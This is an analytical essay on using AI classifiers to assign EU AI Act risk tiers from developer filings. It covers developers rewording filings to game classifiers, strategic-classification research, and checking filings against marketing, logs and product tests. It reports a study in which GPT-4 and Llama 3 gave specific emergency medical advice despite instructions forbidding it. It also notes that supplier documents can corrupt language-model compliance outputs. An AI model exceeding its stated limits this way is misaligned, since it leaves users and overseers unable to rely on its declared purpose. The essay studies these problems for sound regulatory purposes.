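The experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a scale interpreted like the kappa in the health app study. One credit-scoring system received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one habitually strict and the other habitually lenient. Without them, agreement would have been 0.786.

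Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, with an agreement of 0.863, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.849. Gemini was within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. These results don't show that Gemini was more reliable than the experts, because agreement among the experts was measured with a different statistic. The models also had an easier target, since the median of three ratings removes much of the individual experts' strictness or leniency.

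OpenAI's smaller o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and stricter on only 1.7%. An agency that used it would have accepted the developer's account too readily. Asking GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the bias but made its ratings less accurate on every other measure. An agency would therefore benefit from measuring whether a model is too lenient or too strict before using it, because telling it to be stricter may not correct the bias.

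The published AIReg-Bench scores only cover models up to 2025, and the newest model named in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, from the second quarter of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, and today's best would probably misread fewer descriptions, but nobody has yet run the tests on them.

### How well people do

People, the obvious alternative to a classifier, aren't very accurate either. In 2023, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, in *Tough Decisions?*, asked 16 people, seven with legal backgrounds, to sort one-sentence descriptions into the tiers of the draft AI Act. Each person sorted four descriptions unaided and four with a decision tree.

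Half of the cases were easy ones that the draft mentioned, such as a spam filter. On these, 21 of 32 answers were correct without the tree (65.6%) and 23 of 32 with it (71.9%), a gain of only two answers. On the hard cases, which had no agreed answer, people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, and less with the tree than without it.

These people had one sentence and a minute or two to judge each case, and many knew nothing about the Act. A trained examiner with a full file should do much better, but nobody has published a comparison of such examiners with a classifier on the same filings. An agency could run one by having examiners and the classifier separately rate the same hundred submissions.

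### Descriptions with nothing to hide

None of these descriptions was written to get a lower tier. The prompt for the Greek benchmark's prohibited scenarios required each one to "clearly violate" the Act. One result is a retail system that influences shoppers through hidden audio "without their conscious awareness", which a real developer would describe as in-store sound design.

The AIReg-Bench excerpts are subtler. Marino and colleagues revised their instructions after early versions produced far too obvious violations, and the legal experts found most of the final excerpts plausible. But the model that wrote them usually had instructions to breach a particular article in a particular way, so it had no reason to keep the breach out of the text, whereas a developer gaming the system would leave it out.

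All of these tests therefore measure how well a classifier reads documentation, not how well it resists gaming. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get the result they want. An experiment to measure resistance to gaming would need to keep the product the same and change only the wording.

Real filings would make better test material, but Marino and colleagues found almost no public technical documentation written for the AI Act. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* is an open collection of AI systems with their risk classes, intended partly for research. Its 2023 analysis didn't consider the Article 6(3) exemption, so it can't be used to test classification under the part of the law where wording matters most.

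### A thousand submissions

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are truly high-risk. Its classifier catches 88% of these, the recall from the Greek benchmark, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a slightly lower rate than the benchmark implies.

| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 176 | 40 | 216 |
| Classifier clears | 24 | 760 | 784 |
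| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

About 81% of the flags are right, and developers will dispute many of the wrong ones. Nobody will complain about the 24 missed systems, which make up about 3% of the cleared submissions. An examiner who reads 100 cleared submissions at random should expect to find three missed systems. If the classifier recognises doubtful cases well, the 100 cleared submissions it refers to a person should contain many more than three. Comparing the two counts is a simple way to check whether the referral rule works.

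The 24 is itself uncertain. The plausible range for recall in the benchmark corresponds to anything from about 13 to 40 missed systems.

The results also depend on how common high-risk systems are. If only 50 of the 1,000 submissions were high-risk, the same classifier would catch 44, miss 6 and raise about 48 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. An agency might respond by raising the threshold for flagging, which would cause the classifier to miss more high-risk systems.

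These are the numbers for developers who describe their products candidly. Some of the 176 would get through if their developers reworded the descriptions.

### The case for automation

The best argument for classifiers is that careful human assessment is slow and expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for one compliance assessment under the AI Act. Assigning a tier should take less time, but even at half a day each, 1,000 submissions would take 500 working days. If examiners read only the 216 flagged submissions and 100 referrals, they would need 158 days. Developers would also get a provisional answer the same day.

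O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, both expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, they propose that some AI laws should take effect only once software can do much of the compliance work. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects the cost of compliance to fall almost to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, because some tasks need people and some rules impose waiting periods that software cannot shorten.

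Their sample law would fine people who export certain dangerous AI models without permission. It would take effect only once a tool can tell whether a model is covered with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. These numbers are illustrative. At those error rates, the 1,000 submissions would have two missed systems instead of 24 and eight false alarms instead of 40.

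Showing that a classifier meets such a standard would take far more evidence than anyone has collected for risk tiers. A classifier that missed none of 86 high-risk cases could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an agency would need to test the classifier on about 300 high-risk cases with reliable reference tiers and find no misses.

The tool in the sample law would also assess the AI model itself, so careful wording wouldn't get a developer past it. Careful wording could still mislead a classifier that reads descriptions. O'Keefe and Frazier recognise this problem in another proposal, under which companies that use an approved compliance tool would face fewer inspections or get the benefit of the doubt in court. They would deny these benefits to a company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, but enforcing that would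 require somebody to find out what the company left out.

The other main advantage of using a classifier is consistency. Two human examiners may put the same product in different tiers, as the disagreements among legal experts suggest, and a developer could reasonably find that unfair. A classifier can be set up to give identical descriptions the same tier almost every time.

But when a description is false, reading it consistently produces the same wrong tier every time. If the hiring tool's filing leaves out the ranking, even a perfect reader will put the tool in the lower tier. Among ten human examiners, one might have seen a similar product and ask for a demonstration. When a single classifier reads every filing, a phrase that works for one developer will probably work for the rest, and a consultancy needs to discover it only once. The classifier can be adjusted to flag particular phrases,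 but it can't detect a ranking feature the filing doesn't mention.

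## Testing whether rewording lowers the tier

Suppose the classifier rates the hiring tool as high-risk because the developer wrote in the filing that it "ranks applicants by suitability". The developer's easiest response is to reword the filing and resubmit it. An authority can find out in advance how often this would lower the rating by giving its classifier several descriptions of the same product.

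### The developer's calculation

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a game between a decision-maker and the people being classified. It starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy an attic full of unread books without breaking any rule, and the number of books would stop predicting how well a child does at school.

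In the game, the decision-maker publishes a classifier, and each applicant can then pay to alter what the classifier sees. For risk tiers, let *x* be the developer's candid description. The developer submits whichever description *y* gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is how much the developer values the tier that *y* receives, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. The developer keeps the candid description unless the value gained from a lower tier exceeds the lowest cost of achieving it.

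Suppose the lower tier saves €30,000, within the range Mills reports. A consultant charges €1,000 to reword the filing, and one rewording in four succeeds. Without the ranking feature, the developer would lose €200,000 in sales.

| What the developer does | Expected saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the candid description | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Rewords the description | €7,500 | €1,000 | €6,500 |
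| Removes the ranking | €30,000 | €200,000 | −€170,000 |

At these prices, rewording is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of lowering the tier. A developer who asks a language model for a new draft pays almost nothing, so even a tiny chance of success justifies trying.

If faking has a steady price, the decision-maker can raise the threshold. Suppose a school used to treat owning 100 books as the mark of a promising pupil, and families would pay for at most 50 extra books to get a place. The school can then require 150. Families with 90 books can't reach that number, while families with 100 can, although they have to buy 50 books they don't need.

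A stricter threshold doesn't prevent gaming through wording, because writing "organises" takes no more effort than writing "ranks". If developers can submit any text equally easily, the developer of a ranking tool can submit the same text as the developer of a date-ordered list, and no classifier can distinguish the two tools from that text alone.

A classifier should rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily rephrase a message, but removing a malware link would defeat the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the researchers had only a rough estimate of how hard it was for spammers to change their messages.

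For the hiring tool, the material written for customers is the nearest thing to that link:

| What the classifier reads | Cost of changing it while keeping the ranking |
|---|---|
| The verb in the statement of purpose | A few minutes |
| The choice of facts in a prose summary | A few minutes |
| The answer to "What determines the order of applicants?" | A false statement, and the risk of a penalty |
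| The customer manual | Customers who can't use the feature they paid for |
| The sales page | Lost sales |

### Later theory

Economists and computer scientists have since distinguished gaming from improvement. Studying for an exam might make a child a better pupil, but buying books that go unread doesn't. Deleting the scoring feature is an improvement in this sense.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that in most of this theory the decision-maker can only adjust the classifier. If a feature is informative but easy to fake, the decision-maker can only give it less weight or drop it, which hurts honest applicants. They also let the decision-maker check claims.

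In their example, a loan applicant needs a better score and can either earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or overstate some assets, at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught cheating loses another 2. If the lender catches 5% of cheats, overstating assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant cheats. If it catches 40%, cheating costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential instead and the lender can use the asset figure again.

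How easy a feature is to game depends partly on how often somebody checks it. Checking helps with factual answers on a form but not with vague phrases such as "organises applications".

Other researchers whom Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite have designed rules for applicants who withhold information and found that some randomness in a rule reduces the advantage from manipulating it. However, Hardt and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable for some cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a rule that is only better than similar rules. An authority is better off testing its existing classifier than searching for the best one.

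### Phone users in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested the idea on people with money at stake. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated Kenyan lending apps, which decide on loans from such data and have had trouble with gaming. (One swindler worked out a lender's rules with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.)

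The researchers first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could fake each behaviour. The number of texts they sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours.

Björkegren and colleagues then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. They compared a standard rule with a robust one. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted income when nobody was trying to influence the result. The robust rule allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour, and so gave much less weight to outgoing texts. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours, while others were told only what the app was meant to predict.

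Across all the characteristics they tested, the typical error in the payments was:

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. After disclosure, the robust rule's advantage was clear only when all the characteristics were taken together, and for income alone it could easily have been chance.

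Participants who couldn't see the formula guessed it poorly. About 61% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one the formula rewarded. When they could see it, 75% went in the rewarded direction.

In simulations, dropping every feature that people can easily fake sometimes made the predictions worse, because such features still carry information. A classifier of AI systems should therefore use the statement of purpose, even though it is easy to fake.

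The percentages don't apply directly to AI filings. Phone use was a weak predictor of income, and participants had to change their behavior to earn a few dollars. Developers only need to reword a document and may save tens of thousands of euros, so the effect on a text classifier could well be larger.

### Company filings written for machines

Software has been reading American companies' reports for longer than it has been reading AI developers' documentation. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Much of the software that downloads these reports helps investors decide what to buy and sell.

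In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that companies write for this software. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and it became a leading reference for programs that measure tone. Afterwards, companies that expected many machine downloads used fewer of the listed words. They did not cut back in the same way on words from an older Harvard dictionary that human readers had known for years.

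That comparison makes innocent explanations less likely. If these companies had simply been reporting better news, negative words from both lists should have become rarer. In the version published in 2023, Cao and colleagues added a second event, the 2018 release of the language model BERT, and found a stronger effect among companies with more to gain.

A one standard deviation increase in a company's share of machine downloads was associated with a drop in listed words of 0.1 percentage points of the whole text, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report. That small drop may still be enough to change the result if a program counts words, even when the company's finances stay the same. The European Commission's draft guidelines give developers something similar to a word list by including sample descriptions of exempt systems.

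Companies can also leave things out. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* reports that some companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts that companies will deliberately omit more as AI reading spreads, partly because AI errors give them cover for what they withhold.

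The evidence on AI-written text is more reassuring. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead relied on it less. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* also found that company remarks that looked AI-written were more positive and expressed less uncertainty. A developer who asks a language model to draft a filing may therefore get a flattering description without intending to game anything.

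### Matched descriptions of one product

An authority could test the effect of rewording in five steps:

1. Choose about 100 high-risk products that the classifier already flags, and a similar number that aren't high-risk.
2. Give several independent experts full access to each product and have them agree on its reference tier.
3. Write down the facts about each product, which stay fixed for the rest of the test.
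4. Write matched descriptions from those facts.
5. Run every description through the whole process, including the form and the rules for referral, several times.

For the hiring tool, the matched descriptions might look like this:

| Version | Text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | "Scores applicants against the job advertisement and lists them by score" | The starting point |
| Neutral paraphrase | "Lists applicants by a score based on the job advertisement" | Whether any change of words matters |
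| Different emphasis | "Helps recruiters, who make every decision, to organise applications. Applicants appear in order of their match score" | Whether reassuring language outweighs the facts |
| Less complete | "Organises applications for recruiters, who make every decision" | Whether the classifier notices a missing fact |
| Different stated purpose | "Document management software for personnel departments, with a match score for each file" | Whether a new label hides the use |

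The authority should add descriptions that a language model drafts under two instructions. The first is to describe the product. The second is to write the description most likely to get a low tier without saying anything false. If the first instruction alone lowers the tier, the problem will affect honest developers too.

The main result is the downgrade rate, the share of correctly flagged systems whose tier falls when only the description changes. The authority should calculate it separately for each version of the description, because the remedies differ. If a change of emphasis lowers the tier, the classifier is misinterpreting the facts and needs better rules or a better model. If an omission lowers it, the process isn't treating missing answers as a reason for the higher tier.

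Some changes to the stated purpose legitimately lower the tier, so the experts should identify and exclude them. To do this, they should see the contracts and sales pages, which stay the same in every version.

Some tiers will fall by chance. If 12 of 100 flagged systems drop to a lower tier under a change of emphasis and five drop under a neutral paraphrase, some of the 12 probably dropped because the classifier is unstable, not because the writing was persuasive. A developer can exploit this instability by trying more drafts. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 40% of the time. The authority should also report how many systems receive a lower tier on at least one of, say, ten attempts.

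Even a test of 100 systems gives only a rough estimate of the downgrade rate. If 12 are downgraded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. Results for products that aren't high-risk matter too, because a classifier that flagged everything as high-risk would have a downgrade rate of zero and be useless.

Writing hundreds of descriptions by hand would be slow, but an authority could adapt the code that Marino and colleagues have published. It uses a language model to write an overview of each system and a profile of its compliance, and then the documentation. The authority could therefore keep the overview and profile the same and vary only the documentation. Lawyers should then check that the resulting documents are plausible.

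The test should include every document in a filing, because *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) found that text in supplier documents can corrupt the compliance outputs that language models write.

### The thousand submissions again

In the earlier example, the classifier caught 176 of 200 high-risk systems and missed 24. Suppose the developers of half of those 176 systems reword their descriptions, and a quarter of the rewordings succeed. The 88 rewordings produce 22 more misses, so the total rises from 24 to 46 and recall falls from 88% to 77%.

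Recall after rewording is r × (1 − a × d), where r is the recall before rewording, a is the share of developers who reword and d is the downgrade rate.

| Developers who reword | Rewordings that succeed | Systems missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 24 | 88% |
| Half | A quarter | 46 | 77% |
| All | A quarter | 68 | 66% |
| All | Half | 112 | 44% |

The matched descriptions provide an estimate of d, but not of how many developers will reword. That depends on what the lower tier saves them and how much time or money rewording takes. If consultants offer it as a routine service, nearly all developers may do it.

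The agency could easily overlook the change. With 22 more misses, the number of flagged systems falls from 216 to 194, and the share of flags that are correct falls only from 81% to 79%. Officials might conclude that developers were building safer products. The change is easier to see among the cleared submissions, where an examiner who reads 100 at random should now expect to find about six high-risk systems instead of three.

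### Publishing the classifier's rules

The Kenyan results are an argument for keeping the formula secret. Participants who couldn't see it mostly failed to game it, and disclosing the standard rule made it much less accurate. In Colombia, too, the sharp drop in the distribution of poverty scores appeared only after officials learned the formula.

But secrecy tends not to last. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier may leak and that outsiders can often infer this information from its decisions, as the swindler with the SIM cards did. Consultancies would soon know which phrases lower the tier, while a small developer filing for the first time would not, so secrecy would favour the companies best placed to game the process.

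Many companies that keep their rules secret also retrain their classifiers as people adapt. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining worked about as well as the robust rule after roughly four rounds, then got worse. An AI authority would also often retrain on filings without knowing their true tier.

An authority also has less to hide than a credit scorer, because the AI Act and the Commission's draft guidelines are already public. It can keep secret only the details of its own system, such as its prompts, its thresholds and the weight it gives each document. Honest developers have a good claim to know which facts decide their tier, and they need the reasons for a decision to challenge it.

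The authority should probably publish the questions, the legal rules and the reasons for each decision, but not the exact thresholds or the test descriptions. It should also limit how many drafts a developer can run through the classifier before filing, and keep a record of them. These measures should still work if the thresholds and test descriptions become known. In Kenya, the robust rule did at least as well as the standard one even when participants couldn't see the formula, so preparing for disclosure seems to have little downside.

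Before publishing its rules, an authority can estimate how many more misses publication would cause. Showing the rules to a few developers as a trial is risky because, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight argued in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a rule revealed to some people can leak to everyone. Hiring writers bound by confidentiality is safer. One group would reword the descriptions knowing only the law, and another would also see the classifier's prompts and thresholds. Suppose half of the 176 developers reword their descriptions. If the downgrade rate was 20% for the first group and 25% for the second, publishing everything would add about four misses. If the rates were 5% and 50%, it would add about 40, and the authority would need a better classifier before it published anything more.

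## Checking the description against the product

Even a classifier that resists clever wording can't distinguish a ranking tool from a date-ordered list if both developers submit the same text and form answers.

Reading can catch a careless liar, such as a developer who describes a date-ordered list on page 2 and a match score on page 9. For a consistent filing, the calculation is:

odds that the tool ranks people, after reading = odds before reading × (how often developers of ranking tools submit this text ÷ how often developers of date-ordered lists do)

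If both groups submit the text equally often, the fraction is 1 and the examiner learns nothing from reading it about whether the filing is true. This applies to both an experienced lawyer and the best language model, so the examiner needs evidence that would look different if the filing were false.

### Evidence ranked by how hard it is to fake

The table runs from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest.

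| Evidence | What the examiner can learn about the hiring tool | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and manuals | Whether the developer sells ranking to recruiters | Rewriting the pages, at the cost of lost sales and confused users |
| Customer contracts | Which functions the developer promised, and for what use | A customer willing to sign a misleading contract |
| Source code and settings | Whether a ranking function exists and who can turn it on | Handing over a different version from the one customers run |
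| Usage logs | What recruiters saw and opened | Altering thousands of entries so that they still agree with each other |
| Direct tests of the product | What the tool does with CVs the examiner chose | Making the product behave differently for the examiner |

This order is a rule of thumb, because who supplies the evidence also matters. A contract from a customer is better evidence than a log that the developer exported and had time to edit. A test on a demonstration account is worth little if the developer has turned the ranking off for the test. The examiner should therefore get at least one piece of evidence from a customer, or test the product through an ordinary customer account.

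### Comparing a filing with the marketing

The easiest check is to read what the developer tells buyers. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, did this for American medical devices. Many devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clark and colleagues reviewed the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public summaries of these clearances from November 2021 to March 2022, picked out 119 devices with significant software, and compared each device's summary with its developer's web pages.

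| Category | What put a device in it | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The marketing matched the summary: both mentioned AI or similar algorithms (44 devices), or neither did (52) | 96 |
| Contentious | The summary didn't mention AI, but the marketing hinted at it with words such as "smart" | 8 |
| Discrepant | The summary didn't mention AI, but the marketing claimed it or used terms such as "machine learning" | 15 |

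The categories are somewhat loose. "Predictive analytics" appears in the definitions of both contentious and discrepant devices, so another team might have sorted some of the 23 differently. (The 84% consistency rate in the paper's abstract counts each contentious device as half consistent. The plain share is 81%.)

A device with this kind of discrepancy may still be in the right class, because the class depends on what the device is for and how much harm it could do, and adding AI need not change either. The company may also have exaggerated its use of AI, since the term helps sell products. Clark and colleagues stress that they weren't suggesting the devices were unsafe.

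One of their examples, NovaGuide 2, has a more useful discrepancy. According to its clearance summary, it is an ultrasound system that measures and displays blood flow in the brain. It counted as discrepant because it was advertised as having "cutting-edge AI", but it was also advertised as identifying brain diseases. The second claim matters more to an examiner assigning a tier because it concerns the device's purpose.

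Comparing documents also misses anything the developer left out of both. The 52 devices with no AI in either document counted as consistent, and a device whose developer hid an AI function from both would be counted with them. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale, because it compares the data safety labels of 6,051 Android apps with their privacy policies.

### Apple's privacy labels

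Privacy researchers can go further, because they can watch an app send data. Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, which require each app's developer to declare what data the app collects and why. Apple stated that it had not verified the answers.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels with what the apps did. Its software installed each app on a modified iPhone and tapped through it for three minutes. It recorded which personal data the app requested from the phone, looked for the same data in the outgoing traffic, and inferred the purpose from clues such as the receiving address.

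Of the 5,102 apps that ran successfully, 3,423 (67%) had labels that didn't match their behaviour. Developers had failed to declare some of the data in 3,281 apps, declared the wrong purpose for some data in 1,628, and declared only some of the purposes in 677. Many apps had more than one of these problems. Xiao and colleagues selected apps that could access sensitive data or had labels that contradicted their privacy policies, so the 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store.

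Four students explored 81 apps by hand to find out how much the software missed, and they found 122 mismatches. The software reported 75 mismatches, and 89% of those were correct. Xiao and colleagues give its recall as 61%, though their counts imply about 55%. The software often couldn't get past a login screen or reach every part of an app in the time allowed.

In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that outside software cannot control. They built a Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and keyboard, and used it to explore 324 apps for up to 20 minutes each. In 188 apps (58%), they found at least one data flow that the developer had not properly disclosed. They saw 64 apps send data whose collection the developer had explicitly denied on the label.

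Testers have to use a product as well as watch it. On a separate set of 50 apps, Xiong and colleagues recorded 1,276 distinct requests to outside servers while using the apps, but only 405 when they left the apps open and untouched for the same length of time. Tests like these can prove that a product does something, but failing to detect a behavior may only mean that the tester didn't reach the screen that triggers it.

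Many of the false labels look like honest mistakes. Developers often build in other companies' code for advertising or usage statistics, and may not know what data it collects. Xiao and colleagues checked the advice that 18 popular suppliers of such code publish on filling in the label, and found it incomplete, wrong or vague in 14 cases. Flurry's analytics code, for example, collected precise locations from 76 apps, but Flurry didn't advise developers to declare this. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model similarly depends on its supplier. But 347 developers declared that they needed data to make the app work when the apps used it for advertising, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that some of these false declarations were deliberate.

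Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to Apple, which reproduced them, and to 119 developers, ten of whom replied. Two agreed to improve their disclosures, five argued that their labels already covered the data, and four disputed the findings or the researchers' classification (some replies made several points). One developer argued that "Usage Data" covered a device identifier, although Apple requires developers to declare identifiers separately. Developers will make similar arguments about risk tiers. Even after a test shows that a score sets the order of applicants, the developer can argue that the score is only preparatory.

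### Language models that exceed their stated purpose

An examiner can at least list the buttons in an ordinary app, but a chatbot's buttons don't show what it can be used for, because it will attempt almost any request. Its developer can therefore honestly state a narrow purpose and still be wrong about what the product does.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025). The figures here come from their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They told each model that it was a support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it must not replace a doctor's judgement or give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care and emergencies such as cardiac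 arrest and opioid overdose. They ran each of five scenarios five times because a model's answers vary.

On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the rules. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama 3's 25 contained the kind of specific advice that would make software a medical device. These are May 2024 models, and current ones may follow such instructions better. But a developer who files a model's instructions as proof of its limited purpose should also have to show that the model follows them in difficult cases.

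The results don't show that either model was an unlawful device, because a product's status under US law also depends on its intended use. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that most language models come with disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but people use them that way anyway. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health's intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should intervene.

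The FDA has also changed its guidance since the experiment. Its earlier guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single specific recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that under guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA won't enforce the device rules against some of this software if only one option is clinically appropriate. In the FDA's examples, software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device, so most of the emergency answers would probably still qualify as device output. Examiners should keep a product's raw answers along with their own verdicts, so that someone can reassess the answers when the rules change.

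### Searching for contradictions with AI

A language model can read every brochure, help page and release note for one product in minutes, while a person could take days. An examiner can then check what the model finds. For each statement in the filing, the model should look for passages that support or contradict it, copy them word for word with their web address and date, and propose a test if it finds nothing. Ordinary software can then catch invented quotations by confirming that the copied words appear on the saved page.

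*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that does something similar for risks. The system combines a description of an AI use with a risk from a standard list to form a claim, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice controls. It splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for passages about each, and estimates whether the passages support them. It then produces a "risk card" with links to the evidence.

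LITMUS's main advantage is its links. When Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations from an ordinary language model, GPT-OSS-120B, only a third matched the title of a real paper. LITMUS's advantage in judgement was less clear. Tirupathi and colleagues tested both systems on 200 real incidents, rewritten as neutral descriptions, and 120 invented cases in which the risk didn't apply.

| Wording of the claim | System | Risks missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 120 |
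|---|---|---|---|
| "X is a risk" | LITMUS | 4 | 33 |
| "X is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 32 |
| "X is not a risk" | LITMUS | 23 | 11 |
| "X is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 55 |

LITMUS missed almost six times as many risks when the claim was worded negatively, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to wording. An examiner who uses such a tool should try both wordings and look closely at any case where the verdict changes.

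LITMUS also treats missing evidence as evidence against a risk. In one error, involving software that forecasts house prices, it rejected the risk after finding papers about highly accurate models, even though the property company Zillow had closed a division because its price predictions were inaccurate. LITMUS doesn't rate the credibility of its web sources, and it finds less evidence when the description is short, so a developer would benefit from writing less. Human reviewers also disagreed. When three experts reviewed 50 results, pairs of them agreed only 67% of the time on whether a passage was relevant and 62% on whether LITMUS had correctly labelled it as supporting or contradicting the claim.

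LITMUS can't currently expose a false filing because it takes the description as true. To check the description, somebody would have to change the claim to "this product ranks applicants" and search the developer's own pages instead of the general web. The system can use a different collection of documents, but Tirupathi and colleagues didn't test it for this purpose. It would also need a separate verdict for "nothing found", since a website that doesn't mention ranking doesn't confirm that the tool lists people by date.

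Some documents contain too little to search. Developers often publish a model card, a standard description of an AI model, but *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) found that only 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had copied the text from a small set of other cards. Help pages are likely to be more informative because customers need them to use the product.

### Showing that the hiring tool ranks people

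Suppose the developer of the hiring tool says in the filing that it lists applicants by date of arrival. A language model searches the developer's website and finds a help page for recruiters called "Why is this candidate at the top?" The examiner then asks a customer for the tool's settings and a week of logs, with applicants' names removed.

| Evidence | What the examiner finds | Innocent explanation to rule out |
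|---|---|---|
| Customer help page | "The best matches appear first" | The page describes an old version |
| Settings file | The default order is "match_score" | The customer changed the default |
| Log fields | "screen_position" follows "match_score", not "arrival_time" | The recruiter sorted the list by hand |
| Product test | The same CVs appear in the same order whichever arrived first | The list is alphabetical |

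To test the product, the examiner writes ten CVs and submits them to two identical vacancies, in opposite orders. If the tool lists applicants by date, the two lists will also be in opposite orders. If it ranks them by score, the lists will be the same, or nearly the same if the scores vary a little between runs. To rule out an alphabetical list, the examiner adds a relevant qualification to the bottom CV without changing the name. If that applicant moves up, the order depends on what the CV contains. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies similar what-if reasoning to individual hiring decisions to find bias.

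The test can't show what recruiters do with the list, but the logs can, if they record which applications recruiters opened. In a commentary quoted in *Study* (Craven, 2023), a news report on the marketing comparison, Nigam Shah of Stanford University similarly argued that examiners should look at a model together with the decisions people base on it. The logs may take some work to interpret. According to *Pramana* (2026), auditing a closed hiring tool for bias means reconstructing each candidate's scoring from the logs afterwards.

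### Trade secrets, cost and customer settings

Developers may object that their code and scoring methods are trade secrets. The examiner usually doesn't need to see them, because the tier depends on whether a score sets the order, not on how the tool calculates the score. Xiong and colleagues found mismatches in hundreds of data flows without any source code. If an examiner does need the code, the developer can show it on its own premises, as long as the examiner chooses which files to open and can confirm that customers run the same version.

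The authority should set out these access rights before any dispute. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect. A developer could then offer only the evidence that suits it.

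The time needed to test a product varies widely. With four iPhones, Xiao and colleagues could run about 600 apps a day. A business product takes longer, since the examiner needs an account and realistic test data. Marketing material can also be hard to get. Many of the device companies that Clark and colleagues looked at gave further material only to buyers who requested a demonstration or consultation.

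It therefore makes sense to run the AI search on every filing and test only some of the products. Suppose the search finds apparent contradictions in 80 of 1,000 filings. A person can check them in five working days at half an hour each. If 30 still look suspicious, testing those products at a day each takes another 30 days, compared with 1,000 days to test everything. A developer with carefully edited public pages would escape this search, so the authority also needs to test some products whose filings don't look suspicious.

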